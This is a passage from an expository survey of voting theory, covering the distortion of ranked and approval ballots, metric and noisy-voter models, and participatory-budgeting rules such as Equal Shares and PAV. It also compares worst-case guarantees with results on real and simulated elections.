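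Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) report in *Distortion in Online Voting* that the best deterministic rule for ranked ballots has distortion of order m², compared with only order m for approval ballots with a single threshold. A ranking shows that a voter prefers a to b, but not by how much or whether either is worth anything to the voter, whereas an approval at a known threshold guarantees at least that much utility. This advantage depends on all voters applying the same numerical threshold, but real voters rarely get such an instruction, let alone follow it exactly.

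### The worst utilities for a given set of ballots

Once an election is over, the ballots are fixed, so a worst-case analysis only needs to consider how bad the result could be given those ballots.

Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues proved in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) that, with ranked ballots, the worst utilities are always ones where each voter divides the total of 1 equally among their top r candidates and gives the rest zero. The value of r can differ between voters.

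The reason is that every set of utilities consistent with a ranking is a mixture of these patterns. For example, a voter with utilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is a mixture of 30% (1, 0, 0), 40% (1/2, 1/2, 0) and 30% (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Now let w be the winner and a a rival, and ask whether a's welfare could be more than d times w's. That depends on whether the sum over all voters of

u_i(a) − d × u_i(w)

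can be positive. Each voter's term can be maximized separately, and it is linear in the voter's utilities, so a mixture never does better than the best pattern in it. With m candidates, there are only m patterns per voter to try.

Suppose 90 voters rank a first, b second and c third, and ten rank b first, a second and c third. Each voter's values for the candidates sum to 1. If a wins, the worst case is that the ten value only b and the 90 value all three candidates equally. Then b's welfare is 10 + 30 = 40 and a's is 30, so the distortion is 40/30, or 1.33. With a 55 to 45 split, the worst-case distortion rises to 3.45. Over all possible ballots with three candidates, the best deterministic rule that gives fixed points for each rank has a worst-case distortion of 5.5.

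This makes computation much faster. Checking whether the distortion on a profile exceeds a given d takes a number of steps proportional to n × m, and a search over d finds the exact value. Finding the lottery with the lowest distortion requires a linear program whose size is also proportional to n × m. The previous program, by Boutilier and colleagues, was larger by a factor of about m. On simulated elections with 1,000 voters and 60 candidates, the new program finished in under 150 seconds, while the old one finished within three hours on only one model.

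Ebadian and colleagues also calculated exact worst cases for elections with few candidates:

| Candidates | Best deterministic scoring rule | Best scoring lottery | Harmonic lottery | Golden Rule lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 | 1.99 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 3.17 |

A scoring lottery elects each candidate with probability proportional to their points. The harmonic lottery gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and the Golden Rule adds 1/m to each of these, where m is the number of candidates. As m grows, the Golden Rule's worst-case guarantee has the best growth rate of any scoring lottery, but with five candidates the harmonic lottery's guarantee is clearly better. Choosing a rule by its growth rate can therefore lead to the wrong choice for an ordinary election.

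The same reasoning works for approvals at a common threshold, but the worst-case utilities follow a different pattern: all but at most one of a voter's utilities lie at an end of the range that the ballot allows. Suppose there are three candidates, one seat and a threshold of 1/3. Forty voters approve only a, and 50 approve b and c. AV elects b or c, say b. In the worst case, the 40 have utility 1 for a, and the 50 value all three candidates at almost exactly 1/3. Then a has a welfare of about 56.7 and b about 16.7, so the distortion is 3.4. Electing a would give a worst-case distortion of 3.5, so AV's choice is slightly better by this measure.

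### When nobody chooses the utilities

*Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) covers both the worst case and a model in which utilities come from a known probability distribution. In that model, the best rule elects the candidate with the highest expected welfare given the ballots.

We can apply this to the election with 40 and 50 voters. Assume that every way of dividing a total utility of 1 among the three candidates is equally likely. A voter who approves only a then has an average utility of 2/3 for a and 1/6 for each of the others. A voter who approves b and c has an average of 4/9 for each of them and 1/9 for a. The expected welfare is 32.2 for a and 28.9 each for b and c, so AV elects the wrong candidate. An approval on a ballot with one name represents more utility on average than an approval on a ballot with two, because the voter divides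 the total of 1 among fewer favorites.

The mistake is small, however. The winner's expected welfare is about 90% of a's, whereas worst-case utilities behind the same ballots could reduce it to 29%. If we drop the requirement that each voter's utilities add up to 1 and draw them all independently from one distribution, AV elects the alternative with the highest expected welfare, because every approval then adds the same expected welfare, whoever casts it.

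A third way to judge the winner is by regret, the largest possible difference between the best welfare and the winner's, rather than the largest ratio.

| Winner | Distortion | Regret | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.5 | 33.3 | 32.2 |
| b | 3.4 | 40 | 28.9 |

Regret agrees with the expected welfare here, and distortion doesn't. Distortion is a ratio, so it can be large merely because the winner's welfare is close to zero, even if little is at stake. One small election proves nothing in general, but Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, in *Subset Selection via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, also found the rules that minimize regret more compelling than the rules that minimize distortion. In their experiments, they elected committees from ranked ballots in sets of 10,000 elections, each with ten candidates and eight voters. Some sets used random rankings, and others used rankings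 from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data.

Ranked ballots also allow a simple average-case rule. Suppose each voter values each of three candidates at 1 or 0, decided by a fair coin toss, and ranks them accordingly. The top candidate has utility 1 unless all three values are 0, so its expected utility is 7/8. The second candidate's is 4/8 and the third's is 1/8, so the best rule gives 7, 4 and 1 points. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) reports that this rule, called binomial voting, also comes close to the best possible expected distortion for other distributions of utilities between 0 and 1.

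A rule can have the highest expected welfare of any available rule and still lose a lot of welfare on average. *Beyond the worst case* points out that Boutilier and colleagues sought the rule with the highest expected welfare and proved no bounds on average distortion. The average-case result for AV above also depends entirely on the assumed distribution. For example, if most of the 50 voters who approve b and c strongly favor b, AV's choice was the right one.

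One can also limit the adversary without assuming a distribution. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) describe each candidate by a list of features and assume that a voter's utility is a weighted sum of them, so every voter must have similar utilities for candidates with similar features. They give fast methods for finding the outcome with the lowest distortion on given ballots and test them on recommendation data and opinion surveys.

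### Voters who are not always consistent

Another approach keeps the worst-case utilities but assumes voters are imprecise. Suppose 51 voters value x at 0.01 and y at 0, while 49 value y at 1 and x at 0. If every voter ranks the candidates exactly by utility, x wins by 51 to 49, even though its total welfare is 0.51 and y's is 49.

But a voter who hardly sees a difference between x and y might easily rank them the other way round. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, use the Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter ranks x above y with probability

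1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(x) − u(y))))

A larger β means less noise. With β = 5, the 51 voters rank x first only 51% of the time, while the 49 rank y first 99% of the time. In a large electorate with these proportions, y wins with about 74% of the votes. Strength of preference affects the result because voters with stronger preferences vote for their favorite more consistently.

Alipour and Goyal proved that this changes which rules look good. They allow any utilities between 0 and 1 and assume a very large number of voters. The Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower on each ballot, and Copeland's rule elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. Without noise, both have unbounded distortion when each voter's utilities add up to 1. With noise, the distortion of both is at most

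β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

whatever the number of candidates. This is 2.2 for β = 1, 5.1 for β = 5 and 10.0 for β = 10. Plurality, which counts only first places, has the best growth rate among deterministic rules without noise, of order m². With noise, it does much worse than Borda and Copeland. For β = 5 and 100 candidates, its distortion is at least about 49, because many similar candidates can split the votes of a large group.

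The bound for Borda and Copeland grows with β, so the protection disappears as voters become perfectly consistent. The protection also requires voters' errors to be independent. If a newspaper persuades all 51 lukewarm voters to put x first, x wins again.

These results are for rankings, but the idea carries over to approvals. If voters approved each candidate with probability proportional to utility, with the same factor for everyone, then in a large election the number of approvals would be proportional to welfare and AV would elect the best candidate. Real voters are unlikely to behave exactly this way. But AV can do well with a weaker link between utility and approval than the threshold model assumes, as long as voters are more likely to approve the candidates they value more.

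### Thresholds for a city's budget

Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, gives a practical reason to ask which kind of ballot loses the least. Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, compared four kinds:

- knapsack votes, in which voters choose the set of projects they would fund within the budget
- rankings of projects by value
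- rankings by value for money
- threshold approvals

*Preference Elicitation for Participatory Budgeting* calls threshold approvals "qualitatively superior". The survey *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) gives that paper's bounds for m projects. If all voters get the same fixed threshold, the best lottery over sets of projects has distortion between order √m and m. If each voter gets a randomly drawn threshold, the best lottery has distortion between order log m / log log m and order (log m)². Random thresholds help because a worst-case example can no longer place all the utilities just above or below one known value.

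The survey lists the distortion of deterministic rules with an arbitrary fixed threshold as unbounded. A threshold that is too high does make it unbounded, as the blank ballots showed, but a low one keeps it finite. Suppose the threshold is 1/(2m²), the city funds the affordable set with the most approvals, and every project would fit the budget on its own. The best set is worth at least n/m, and the utilities below the threshold add up to at most half of that. Counting each approval as worth only the threshold then limits the distortion to 4m², which is still very large.

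Benadè and colleagues used ballots from Boston's 2015 and 2016 votes, which had 2,600 and 4,430 voters and ten projects each. They drew samples of five, seven or ten voters and built 50 to 100 profiles for each setting, some of which overlapped. Samples this small are a hard test for a rule because one unusual voter can change the result. Boston's ballots record which projects people chose but not how much they valued them, so any comparison of welfare depends on utilities that researchers filled in.

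### Utility as closeness

Political scientists often picture voters and candidates as points in a space of opinions, where voters prefer candidates closer to them. In this metric model, the best candidate has the smallest total distance to all voters. Distortion is the winner's total distance divided by the best candidate's, so 1 is again perfect.

Modelling preferences as distances limits the adversary more than requiring utilities to add up to 1. If a voter is close to both x and y, then x and y are close to each other, so the choice between them can't matter much to anyone. For ranked ballots, the best deterministic rules have a distortion of 3, however many candidates there are.

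Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, show that AV's distortion in this model can be infinite if voters may choose how widely they approve. For example, when everyone approves every candidate, AV may elect any of them. But if each voter approves the best candidate and every candidate closer to that voter, AV elects the best candidate.

Their main result assumes that all voters approve every candidate within the same distance r. The distortion then depends on p, the share of voters who approve the best candidate:

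- (1 − p)/p if p is at most 1/4
- 3 if p is between 1/4 and 1/2
- (2 − p)/(1 − p) if p is at least 1/2

| Share approving the best candidate | Distortion of AV, at most |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% to 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 5 |
| 90% | 11 |
| 95% | 21 |

All these values are attainable in the worst case, even when opinions lie on a single line.

When voters approve too few candidates, a small remote group can decide the election. Suppose ten of 100 voters live in a distant town and approve the candidate there. The other 90 live near a candidate in the city, but only ten of them are close enough to approve that candidate. Each of the other 80 approves only a different neighbor who is also running. If the distant candidate wins the tie, 90 voters are far from the winner instead of ten, so the distortion is about 9.

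When voters approve too many candidates, their ballots hardly distinguish between them. Suppose each voter approves every candidate within distance r, and 90% of the n voters approve the best candidate. The other 10% are each more than r away from that candidate, so the best candidate's total distance is at least 0.1 × n × r. If the winner is at distance r from the best candidate, electing the winner adds at most r for each voter, or n × r in total, so the winner's total distance is at most 11 times the best candidate's.

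In the middle range, AV matches the best rules for ranked ballots. But the results don't reveal p, because the winner has at least as many approvals as the best candidate, so the winner's share is only an upper limit on p. Sometimes no distance puts p in the middle range. If all the voters are equally far from the best candidate, for example, either everyone approves that candidate or nobody does. Pierczyński and Skowron proved that there is always some common distance that keeps the distortion to at most 11/3 (about 3.67). *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) notes that rankings alone do not reveal this distance. It proposes a protocol in which voters know the results of a poll of first choices, and proves that the distortion then stays below a fixed number however many candidates run.

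Ranked ballots also hide information, since they don't show which candidates voters find acceptable. Pierczyński and Skowron therefore also treated the candidate acceptable to the most voters as the best one. AV elects this candidate when voters mark their ballots truthfully. Suppose 51 voters slightly prefer x to y but find both unacceptable, while 49 find only y acceptable. In a ranked election, x beats y, although nobody finds x acceptable. The loss, which is the difference between the shares of voters who find y and x acceptable, is 49 percentage points. No ranking-based rule can guarantee a loss below 50 points in every election. They measured the loss as a difference because, for every rule, it is easy to construct an election where the ratio is infinite.

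### Approving relative to one's favorite

A ballot can't easily use the same distance cutoff for every voter, because most voters don't know how far they are from a candidate in any unit. *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023) instead has each voter approve every candidate who is at most α times as far away as their favorite. With α = 2.4, a voter whose favorite is at distance 1 approves everyone within distance 2.4, and a voter whose favorite is at distance 10 approves everyone within distance 24.

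Their rule also uses the distances between candidates, which an organizer might estimate from party programs or voting records. For each candidate x, it adds up the distances from x to the nearest approved candidate on each ballot, counting zero for a voter who approves x, and elects the candidate with the smallest sum.

To bound the distortion, let D be a voter's distance to the best candidate o, and f the distance to the voter's favorite. By the triangle inequality, the voter's distance to the winner is at most the distance to some approved candidate plus the distance from there to the winner. The approved candidate is at most α × f away. The rest, summed over all voters, is no larger than the same sum for o, because the rule chose the smallest sum. There are two kinds of voters:

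- If the voter approves o, the sum for o gets nothing from this voter, and f is at most D. The voter contributes at most α × D.
- If the voter doesn't approve o, f is less than D/α. The favorite is at most f + D from o, so the voter contributes at most α × f + f + D, which is less than (2 + 1/α) × D.

The distortion is at most the larger of α and 2 + 1/α. These are equal at α = 1 + √2, which gives a bound of about 2.41, below the 3 achievable with rankings. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule can do better using these approvals and the distances between candidates. Adding full rankings might lower the distortion a little, but not below 2. When opinions lie on a line, a rule that uses approvals and candidate distances can achieve a distortion of about 1.83.

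The guarantee fails if the voting rule doesn't know the distances between candidates. Suppose there are 100 voters, each in exactly the same position as a different candidate, and 99 of the candidates are almost in the same place while one is far away. Each voter is at distance 0 from their favorite and approves only that candidate. Every candidate therefore has one approval, and the rule can't tell from the ballots which one is remote. A deterministic rule may elect the remote candidate, which puts 99 voters far from the winner instead of one, so the distortion is about 99. In general, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of voters. Knowing roughly where the candidates stand is enough to avoid this result, and it requires no further information from the voters.

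## Projects with different costs and a fixed budget

Besides the choice of ballot, participatory budgeting has the problem that projects differ in cost. A park bench and a swimming pool can appear on the same list, and the city may fund any set of projects whose total cost stays within the budget. If every project costs the same, this is an ordinary committee election.

According to *Participatory Budgeting* (2023), the vast majority of cities go through the projects from most votes to fewest, funding each one that fits the remaining budget and skipping the others. When all projects have equal costs, this rule is the same as AV and always achieves the most total approvals, but when costs differ, it has no constant-factor guarantee for that total.

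Suppose the budget is 100. One project costs 100 and has 51 votes, and 100 other projects cost 1 each and have 50 votes each. Funding projects in order of votes selects the big project, which uses the whole budget. The city gets 51 approvals when it could have had 5,000, a ratio of about 0.01. If the budget and the big project's cost are both 10,000 and there are 10,000 small projects, the ratio falls to about 0.0001. Coverage can fall just as much. If each small project has 50 supporters of its own, 5,000 people could have had a project they voted for, but only 51 do.

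Vote order can be defended on the grounds that total approvals count a bench as much as a pool. Researchers often measure a voter's benefit by cost satisfaction, the money spent on projects that voter approved. By that measure, the big project is worth 51 × 100 = 5,100 and the small ones together are worth 50 × 100 = 5,000, so vote order chose correctly.

### Votes per unit of cost

If the aim is to maximize total approvals, the obvious fix is to rank projects by votes divided by cost. The small projects then score 50 each and the big one 0.51, so the city funds all 100 small ones.

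This ranking can also perform badly. Suppose one project costs 100 and has 99 votes, and another costs 1 and has one vote. The cheaper project ranks higher, with 1 vote per unit of cost against 0.99. Funding it leaves too little money for the larger project, so the city gets one approval instead of 99. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* uses elections like this to show that, without limits on costs, neither this ranking nor any proportional rule has a constant guarantee.

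One extra check guarantees at least half the optimal number of approvals. The rule goes down the ranking by votes per unit of cost until some project p doesn't fit, then compares the projects funded so far with the best single project and keeps whichever has more votes. The funded projects and p together cost more than the budget and give the most votes for their cost, so no affordable set can have more approvals than they do combined. Either the funded projects or p must have at least half of that total, and the best single project has at least as many votes as p.

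Funding projects in order of votes can't guarantee much more than half of the maximum possible approvals. With a budget of 100, suppose two projects each cost 50 and have 50 votes, and a third costs 51 and has 52 votes. The third is funded first and leaves too little money for either of the others, so the result is 52 approvals out of a possible 100.

If every project is small compared with the budget, the check isn't needed. Let b be the budget, and c_min and c_max the lowest and highest project costs. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* gives these guarantees on total approvals:

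- ranking by votes per unit of cost: 1 − c_max/b
- vote order: (1 − c_max/b) × c_min/c_max

For a budget of $1 million and projects costing $10,000 to $30,000, the first formula gives 0.97 and the second gives 0.32. In the election with 51 and 5,000 approvals, c_max equals b, so both formulas give zero.

A computer can also quickly find the exact optimum for total approvals by working out the cheapest set of projects that reaches each possible total. The rankings are mainly useful because they are easy to explain to residents.

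### Buying projects with equal shares

Any rule that maximizes total approvals can spend the whole budget on the largest group. *Welfare vs. Representation in Participatory Budgeting* (Fairstein, Meir and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a city that has $1,000 to spend, where everyone approves all the projects in their own district and no others.

| District | Residents | Projects |
|---|---|---|
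| A | 100 | two at $200, six at $100 |
| B | 90 | three at $200, three at $150 |
| C | 10 | one at $150, one at $100 |

Vote order funds all eight projects in district A. That gives 800 approvals, the most possible, and leaves the other 100 residents with nothing.

The Method of Equal Shares, which *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2020) extended from committees to projects with costs, works as follows:

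1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. Here each gets $5, so the districts have $500, $450 and $50.
2. Set aside every project whose supporters don't have enough money left between them to pay for it.
3. For each remaining project, split the cost as evenly as possible among its supporters. Anyone who can't pay an equal part pays whatever they have left.
4. Fund the project with the smallest top payment, and take the payments out of the supporters' shares.
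5. Repeat from step 2 until no group can afford another project.

The method funds five $100 projects in district A at $1 per supporter, which uses up the district's money. It then funds the three $150 projects in district B at $1.67 per supporter. District C has only $50, which isn't enough for any project. The funded projects receive 770 approvals, or 0.96 of the maximum, and 190 of the 200 residents get something they approve.

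This version treats all approved projects as equally valuable. The version for cost satisfaction instead compares the largest payment any supporter would make, divided by the project's cost. As long as each project's supporters can split its cost equally, it funds projects in order from most votes to fewest.

Leftover money, like the $50 in the example, is typical, and *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* notes that in practice the method nearly always needs a second rule to spend it. Baychkov, Brill and Utke (2026), in *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting*, ran the method on 313 real elections with at least 20 projects, and it spent only about 62% of the budget on average. Average spending rose to about 95% when they raised every voter's share step by step and stopped before the total cost exceeded the real budget.

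If the city spends the remainder by votes per unit of cost, or by votes when it measures cost satisfaction, the method's guarantee is

2√(c_min/b) − (c_min + c_max)/b

For the $1 million budget with projects from $10,000 to $30,000, this is 0.16. If every project cost $10,000, it would be 0.18, the same as for a committee of 100.

The proof compares Equal Shares with the ranking by value for money. Both fund the same projects until some supporter of the next project can't pay an equal share of its cost. The rest of the argument is similar to the one for committees, and the worst case is again a project with a middling level of support, now measured relative to its cost.

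The bad example is again ten like-minded voters and 90 loners, this time with 33 shared projects at $30,000 each and private ones at $10,000 each. Every voter has $10,000, so the ten voters together buy three shared projects and each loner buys a private one. Cost satisfaction, the money spent on projects a voter approves, adds up to $1.8 million across all voters. Funding all 33 shared projects and one private one would give $9.91 million, so the ratio is 0.18. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* shows that for cost satisfaction no proportional rule can have a guarantee much above the formula.

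One very cheap project can make the formula useless, though. If the cheapest project in the same city costs $100, the formula gives a negative number.

### Bounds that shrink with turnout

Fairstein and colleagues had earlier derived bounds for several rules. They measure the budget, L, in units of the cheapest project's cost, so L is the largest number of projects the city could fund. N is the number of voters, and "about" means up to a constant factor.

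| Rule | Guarantee on total approvals | Guarantee on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum of total approvals | 1 | 1/(L × c_max) to about 1/L |
| CC | about 1/L | 1 |
| PAV | about (log L)/L | about 1/log L |
| Sequential PAV | 1/(N × L) to 2/N | about 1/N |
| Any rule satisfying EJR | 1/(N × c_max) to about 4/√N | about 1/N |

PAV's worst-case guarantee is much weaker when projects have different costs. Suppose the budget is 100, one voter approves 100 projects costing 1 each, and six others approve a single project costing 100. The small projects together have a PAV score of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/100 = 5.19, and the big one has a score of 6. PAV therefore funds the big project and gets six approvals instead of 100. Its ratio is 0.06, while with equal costs and a committee of 100 it never falls below 0.18.

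Sequential PAV is worse because it selects projects by votes and ignores their costs. If two voters approve a project that costs the whole budget and 1,000 others each approve a different cheap project, it funds the expensive project first and has no money left for the others.

Under EJR, a small group's entitlement can block a project that many more voters approve. Suppose 100 voters share a budget of $100,000, so each has a claim to $1,000. One voter approves two projects that cost $500 each, and the other 99 approve a single project that costs $99,200. EJR entitles the one voter to both $500 projects, but the 99 are $200 short of a claim to theirs. Funding both small projects leaves $99,000, which isn't enough for the large one. Only one voter gets an approved project, although funding the large project and one small one would give all 100 voters one.

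*Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a variant for such cases. It lets supporters buy a project when their money falls a little short, as long as the project fits the overall budget. Here it funds the $99,200 project first and then one of the $500 projects. On the 313 real elections, Baychkov and colleagues found that when both rules were combined with vote order, this variant could do slightly better than Equal Shares on welfare and proportionality.

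*Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* objects to bounds that depend on the number of voters, N, and I think the objection is right. With 1,000 voters, the lower bound for EJR rules is under 0.1% of the optimum, and 68% of the elections in the main public data collection have at least that many voters. Cities also have no control over turnout, though they can limit project costs.

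### Results on real city ballots

Fairstein and colleagues took 130 Warsaw district elections held between 2017 and 2021 from Pabulib, a public library of participatory budgeting data. The elections averaged about 3,000 voters and 36 projects. For both measures, they computed the true optimum and each rule's average ratio to it.

| Rule | Total approvals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum of total approvals | 1 | 0.94 |
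| PAV | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Sequential PAV | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| CC | 0.77 | 1 |
| Equal Shares alone | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Equal Shares, with a tiny value for unapproved projects | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Equal Shares, completed by PAV | 0.997 | 0.95 |

Equal Shares does poorly on its own because it leaves money unspent. The two versions that keep spending lose 3% or less of the total approvals, so proportionality reduced approvals only slightly on these ballots. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) compared Equal Shares with vote order on 35 Amsterdam elections and also found only a small loss in total satisfaction, measured by cost.

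The official results, which mostly come from variants of vote order, allow a rougher check over more years. Pabulib lists the share of voters who approved at least one funded project and the share of all approvals that went to funded projects.

| Vote | Voters with a funded project | Approvals for funded projects |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, citywide, 2020–2026 | 86% to 96% | 38% to 66% |
| Łódź, citywide, 2020–2025 | 61% to 77% | 34% to 54% |
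| Amsterdam Centrum, 2020–2022 | 97% to 99% | 39% to 67% |
| Budapest, citywide, 2024 | 65% | 19% |

These figures are lower limits on the ratios, because no set of projects can cover more voters than took part or receive more approvals than they cast. Warsaw's citywide results therefore always reached at least 0.86 of the best coverage. Łódź may have come equally close to its own optimum. Its voters approved fewer than four projects each on average, compared with seven or more in Warsaw until 2025, so even the best set may leave many of them uncovered.

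The limits also rule out anything like 51 approvals against 5,000 in these votes. Even by the lowest limit, Budapest's, the ratio is at least 0.19. In every citywide vote in the table, the average voter approved more than one funded project, so no single project took the whole budget.

A milder form of the bad cost pattern occurs. Like vote order, Sequential PAV starts with the most approved project regardless of cost. It lost about a third of the total approvals in the Warsaw districts, and its results varied more than any other rule's. Fairstein and colleagues found that it reached only 0.41 of the optimum on 1,000 simulated elections with many cheap projects and a few expensive ones.

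Choosing projects in order of votes often misses the maximum when there are few projects. *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (Neoh, Chooi and colleagues, 2026) checked every affordable set of projects in 338 real elections with at most 13 projects and 10,000 voters. The table gives the share of elections in which each rule reached the maximum.

| Rule | Most total approvals | Largest coverage |
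|---|---|---|
| Vote order | 64% | 53% |
| Votes per unit of cost | 64% | 44% |
| Equal Shares, completed by vote order | 77% | 52% |
| Greedy CC | 45% | 71% |

Equal Shares achieved the highest total approvals more often than vote order did, although it is designed for proportionality. Ranking by votes per unit of cost was no better than vote order, perhaps because, with so few projects, either ranking can leave money unspent when every remaining project costs too much.

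When greedy CC missed the best coverage, it typically still reached about 0.97 of it. This is an estimate from a related score that Neoh and colleagues report, which is close to the square of the coverage ratio in these elections. Baychkov and colleagues left small elections out of their main tests because these often include projects that cost a large part of the budget. The 51-vote example requires such a project, and the project must also get more votes than the cheap ones it displaces.

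## What has been measured on simulated and real elections

Researchers have also run voting rules on tens of thousands of ordinary committee elections, in which candidates have no costs. Lackner and Skowron made the fullest comparison of the results with the worst-case guarantees. They ran 13 rules on four sets of profiles and computed two ratios for each committee, one for total approvals and one for coverage.

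Three of the sets are simulated. Each has 10,000 profiles with 100 candidates, 50 voters and 20 seats, and the ballots have two to four names. The sets differ in how much the voters have in common:

- **Uniform.** Every ballot of a given length is equally likely, so voters agree only by chance.
- **Mallows.** Each profile starts from one reference ranking. For every pair of candidates that a voter's ranking puts in the opposite order, its probability shrinks by a factor φ. With φ = 0.5, a ranking with one swapped pair is half as likely as the reference, and with φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. Lackner and Skowron drew φ at random for each profile, and voters approve their top two, three or four candidates.
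- **Urn.** Voters draw ballots from an urn that starts with one copy of every possible ballot of a given length. After each draw the ballot goes back with many copies of itself, so later voters often repeat earlier ballots exactly.

The other 364 profiles come from rankings in PrefLib and have between 4 and 20 seats. PrefLib had very few approval ballots, so Lackner and Skowron assumed that every voter approves the top i candidates in their ranking, and tried each i from 1 to 20. One set of rankings can therefore account for many of the 364 profiles.

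The experiments used only profiles on which AV reached at most 0.9 of the best coverage and CC at most 0.9 of the best total approvals. This removed elections where one committee is nearly perfect on both measures. It also capped AV's average for coverage and CC's average for total approvals at 0.9.

### Total approvals

The table gives mean ratios. The guarantees are for 20 seats, and where there are two numbers, the true guarantee lies between them. For the smaller PrefLib committees, the guarantees are the same or higher.

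| Rule | Guarantee, k = 20 | PrefLib | Uniform | Mallows | Urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PAV | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.982 | 0.968 |
| Sequential PAV | 0.11 to 0.40 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.965 |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.968 |
| 2-geometric | 0.12 to 0.33 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.979 | 0.947 |
| Sainte-Laguë approval voting | 0.12 to 0.38 | 0.945 | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.942 |
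| 5-geometric | 0.07 to 0.21 | 0.910 | 0.902 | 0.937 | 0.875 |
| Monroe's rule | 0.05 | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.888 | 0.883 |
| Sequential CC | 0.05 | 0.788 | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.602 |
| CC | 0.05 | 0.736 | 0.806 | 0.793 | 0.644 |
| Minimax approval voting | 0 | 0.607 | 0.817 | 0.535 | 0.723 |

(Phragmén's general bound gives only 0.04 for 20 seats. But the rule always elects the most approved candidate first, and that candidate alone has at least 1/20 of AV's total.)

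PAV's approval total averaged at least 0.96 of AV's on every set. Lackner and Skowron proved a guarantee of at least 0.15, and Baychkov's bound raises that to 0.35. The guarantee can't exceed 0.40 because of the bad profile, which for 20 seats has four voters who approve the same candidates and 16 who share no approved candidates with anyone. PAV's committee gets 32 approvals there and AV's gets 80. On the uniform set, AV's 20 winners have just under 70 approvals in total, and PAV's committee has two or three fewer on average.

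A high mean ratio limits how many profiles can have very low ratios, though a few still can. PAV's average shortfall on the uniform set was 0.038, so at most about one profile in 16 can have had a ratio of 0.40 or lower.

Lackner and Skowron concluded that the averages sort the rules in the same way as the guarantees, which is right for the broad groups. PAV and its sequential relatives, whose guarantees shrink roughly like 1/√k, are near the top on every set, while CC and sequential CC, whose guarantees are 1/k, are near the bottom.

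Within the groups, though, the guarantee is a poor predictor of average performance. Monroe's rule has the same guarantee as CC, yet its mean was higher on every set, by 0.07 to 0.24. Phragmén's rule has the same proven guarantee as both but did about as well as PAV, which fits the suspicion that its proven guarantee is low because the proof is weak.

Thiele's backward version of PAV is an even better example. With a single seat it has no positive guarantee, because it can eliminate the candidate with the most approvals first. In these elections it had to eliminate up to 80 candidates, and it still averaged between 0.958 and 0.976.

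### Coverage

| Rule | Guarantee, k = 20 | PrefLib | Uniform | Mallows | Urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5-geometric | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Sequential CC | 0.64 | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Monroe's rule | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| Sainte-Laguë approval voting | 0.60 to 0.67 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| 2-geometric | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.971 |
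| Sequential PAV | 0.20 to 0.51 | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| PAV | 0.51 | 0.962 | 0.949 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| AV | 0.05 | 0.862 | 0.836 | 0.868 | 0.860 |
| Minimax approval voting | 0 | 0.725 | 0.857 | 0.633 | 0.946 |

AV has the largest gap between its worst-case guarantee and its average performance. In the worst case, it represents a twentieth as many voters as the best committee. On these sets it averaged more than four fifths as many, even though Lackner and Skowron had excluded the elections where it did best. On the Warsaw district ballots, which were not filtered this way, the projects with the most total approvals reached 0.94 of the best coverage.

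PAV missed about 5% of the best coverage on the uniform set. With 50 voters, that is two or three people.

On the uniform set, the 5-geometric rule covers 0.2% fewer voters than CC but gets 0.902 of the best total approvals, against CC's 0.806. CC loses some of these approvals by covering the last few voters, but part of the difference comes from ties. Many committees may have the same coverage, and CC does not distinguish between them even if one has far more approvals than another. Lackner and Skowron broke such ties by an arbitrary fixed order.

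Coverage is also a narrow idea of diversity because it treats each voter separately. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a committee to represent many groups of voters, including the opinions that set a group apart from the rest. On real and synthetic ballots, committees chosen with a local version of this requirement did well on several measures of diversity.

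### Where the four sets disagree

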